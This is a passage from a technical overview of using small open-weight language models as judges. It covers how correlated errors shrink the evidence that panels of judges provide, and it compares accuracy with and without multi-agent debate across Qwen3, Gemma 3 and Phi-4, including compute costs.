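Judges in panels of open models also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that judges still shared errors when their model families, prompt styles or training seeds differed. Treating each vote as separate evidence made results look more certain than they were. In samples of 100 pairs, it produced a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

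Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible three-judge panels from their five best judges. The best panel was 0.06 points more accurate than Phi-4 alone but took about three times the work.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations labelled products for online shopping more accurately than any individual judge, even though the panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At those correlations, three judges from one family are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families to about 1.8. Adding a new family therefore helps more than adding a new prompt, but both gains are small.

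### Does debate help?

Small judges can also discuss an answer before they vote on it. Bi and colleagues gave several copies of the same model different instructions, for example to reason deductively or to verify every step. Each copy judged an answer, read and criticised the others' explanations, and could then change its verdict before a majority vote. The table averages results across the three branches of mathematics in their main test, in which the judges had no reference answer.

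| Judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with debate | Wrong answers caught alone | Wrong answers caught with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 70.8% | 83.6% | 44% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.4% | 85.1% | 24% | 70% |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.1% | 87.4% | 41% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.4% | 72.0% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.2% | 71.3% | 50% | 43% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 69.6% | 68.0% | 39% | 36% |

The Qwen3 judges improved by 13 to 23 points, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 gained almost nothing or got worse. Bi and colleagues suggest that those two families are more sensitive to prompt wording during debate.

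The 14B debate also beat the best single judge, Qwen3 30B-A3B, by 1.6 points. Judging by the scores, the test had about 500 answers, so that lead could be chance. In the debate, three copies of the model each judge a case and then revise their verdict, which makes six calls. Six calls to a 14B model take about 28 times as much computation as one call to a model with 3B active parameters. Debate compares better with Qwen3 32B, which uses all of its parameters and scored 84.6% alone. A 4B debate came within a point of that with about three-quarters of the computation and an eighth of the memory. Both computation estimates assume calls of equal length, but the later calls in a debate would be longer because they include the other judges' explanations.

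In Laddha and colleagues' test, debate lowered accuracy in every set-up. Three judges gave verdicts, then criticised and refined them for up to five rounds or until they all agreed. Debating with copies of themselves lowered Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 87.8% to 87.0% and Phi-4-mini's by 0.7 points. The best debate between different models scored 3.3 points lower than its strongest member alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade one that was correct.

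A likely reason for the difference is that only Laddha and colleagues' judges had a reference answer. Without one, one copy could point out an error that the others had missed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 and Phi-4 had no reference answer either and didn't benefit from discussion. It is also unclear how much of Qwen3's gain came from the discussion, since Bi and colleagues compared debate with a single judge and not with a simple majority vote, which would need half as many calls.
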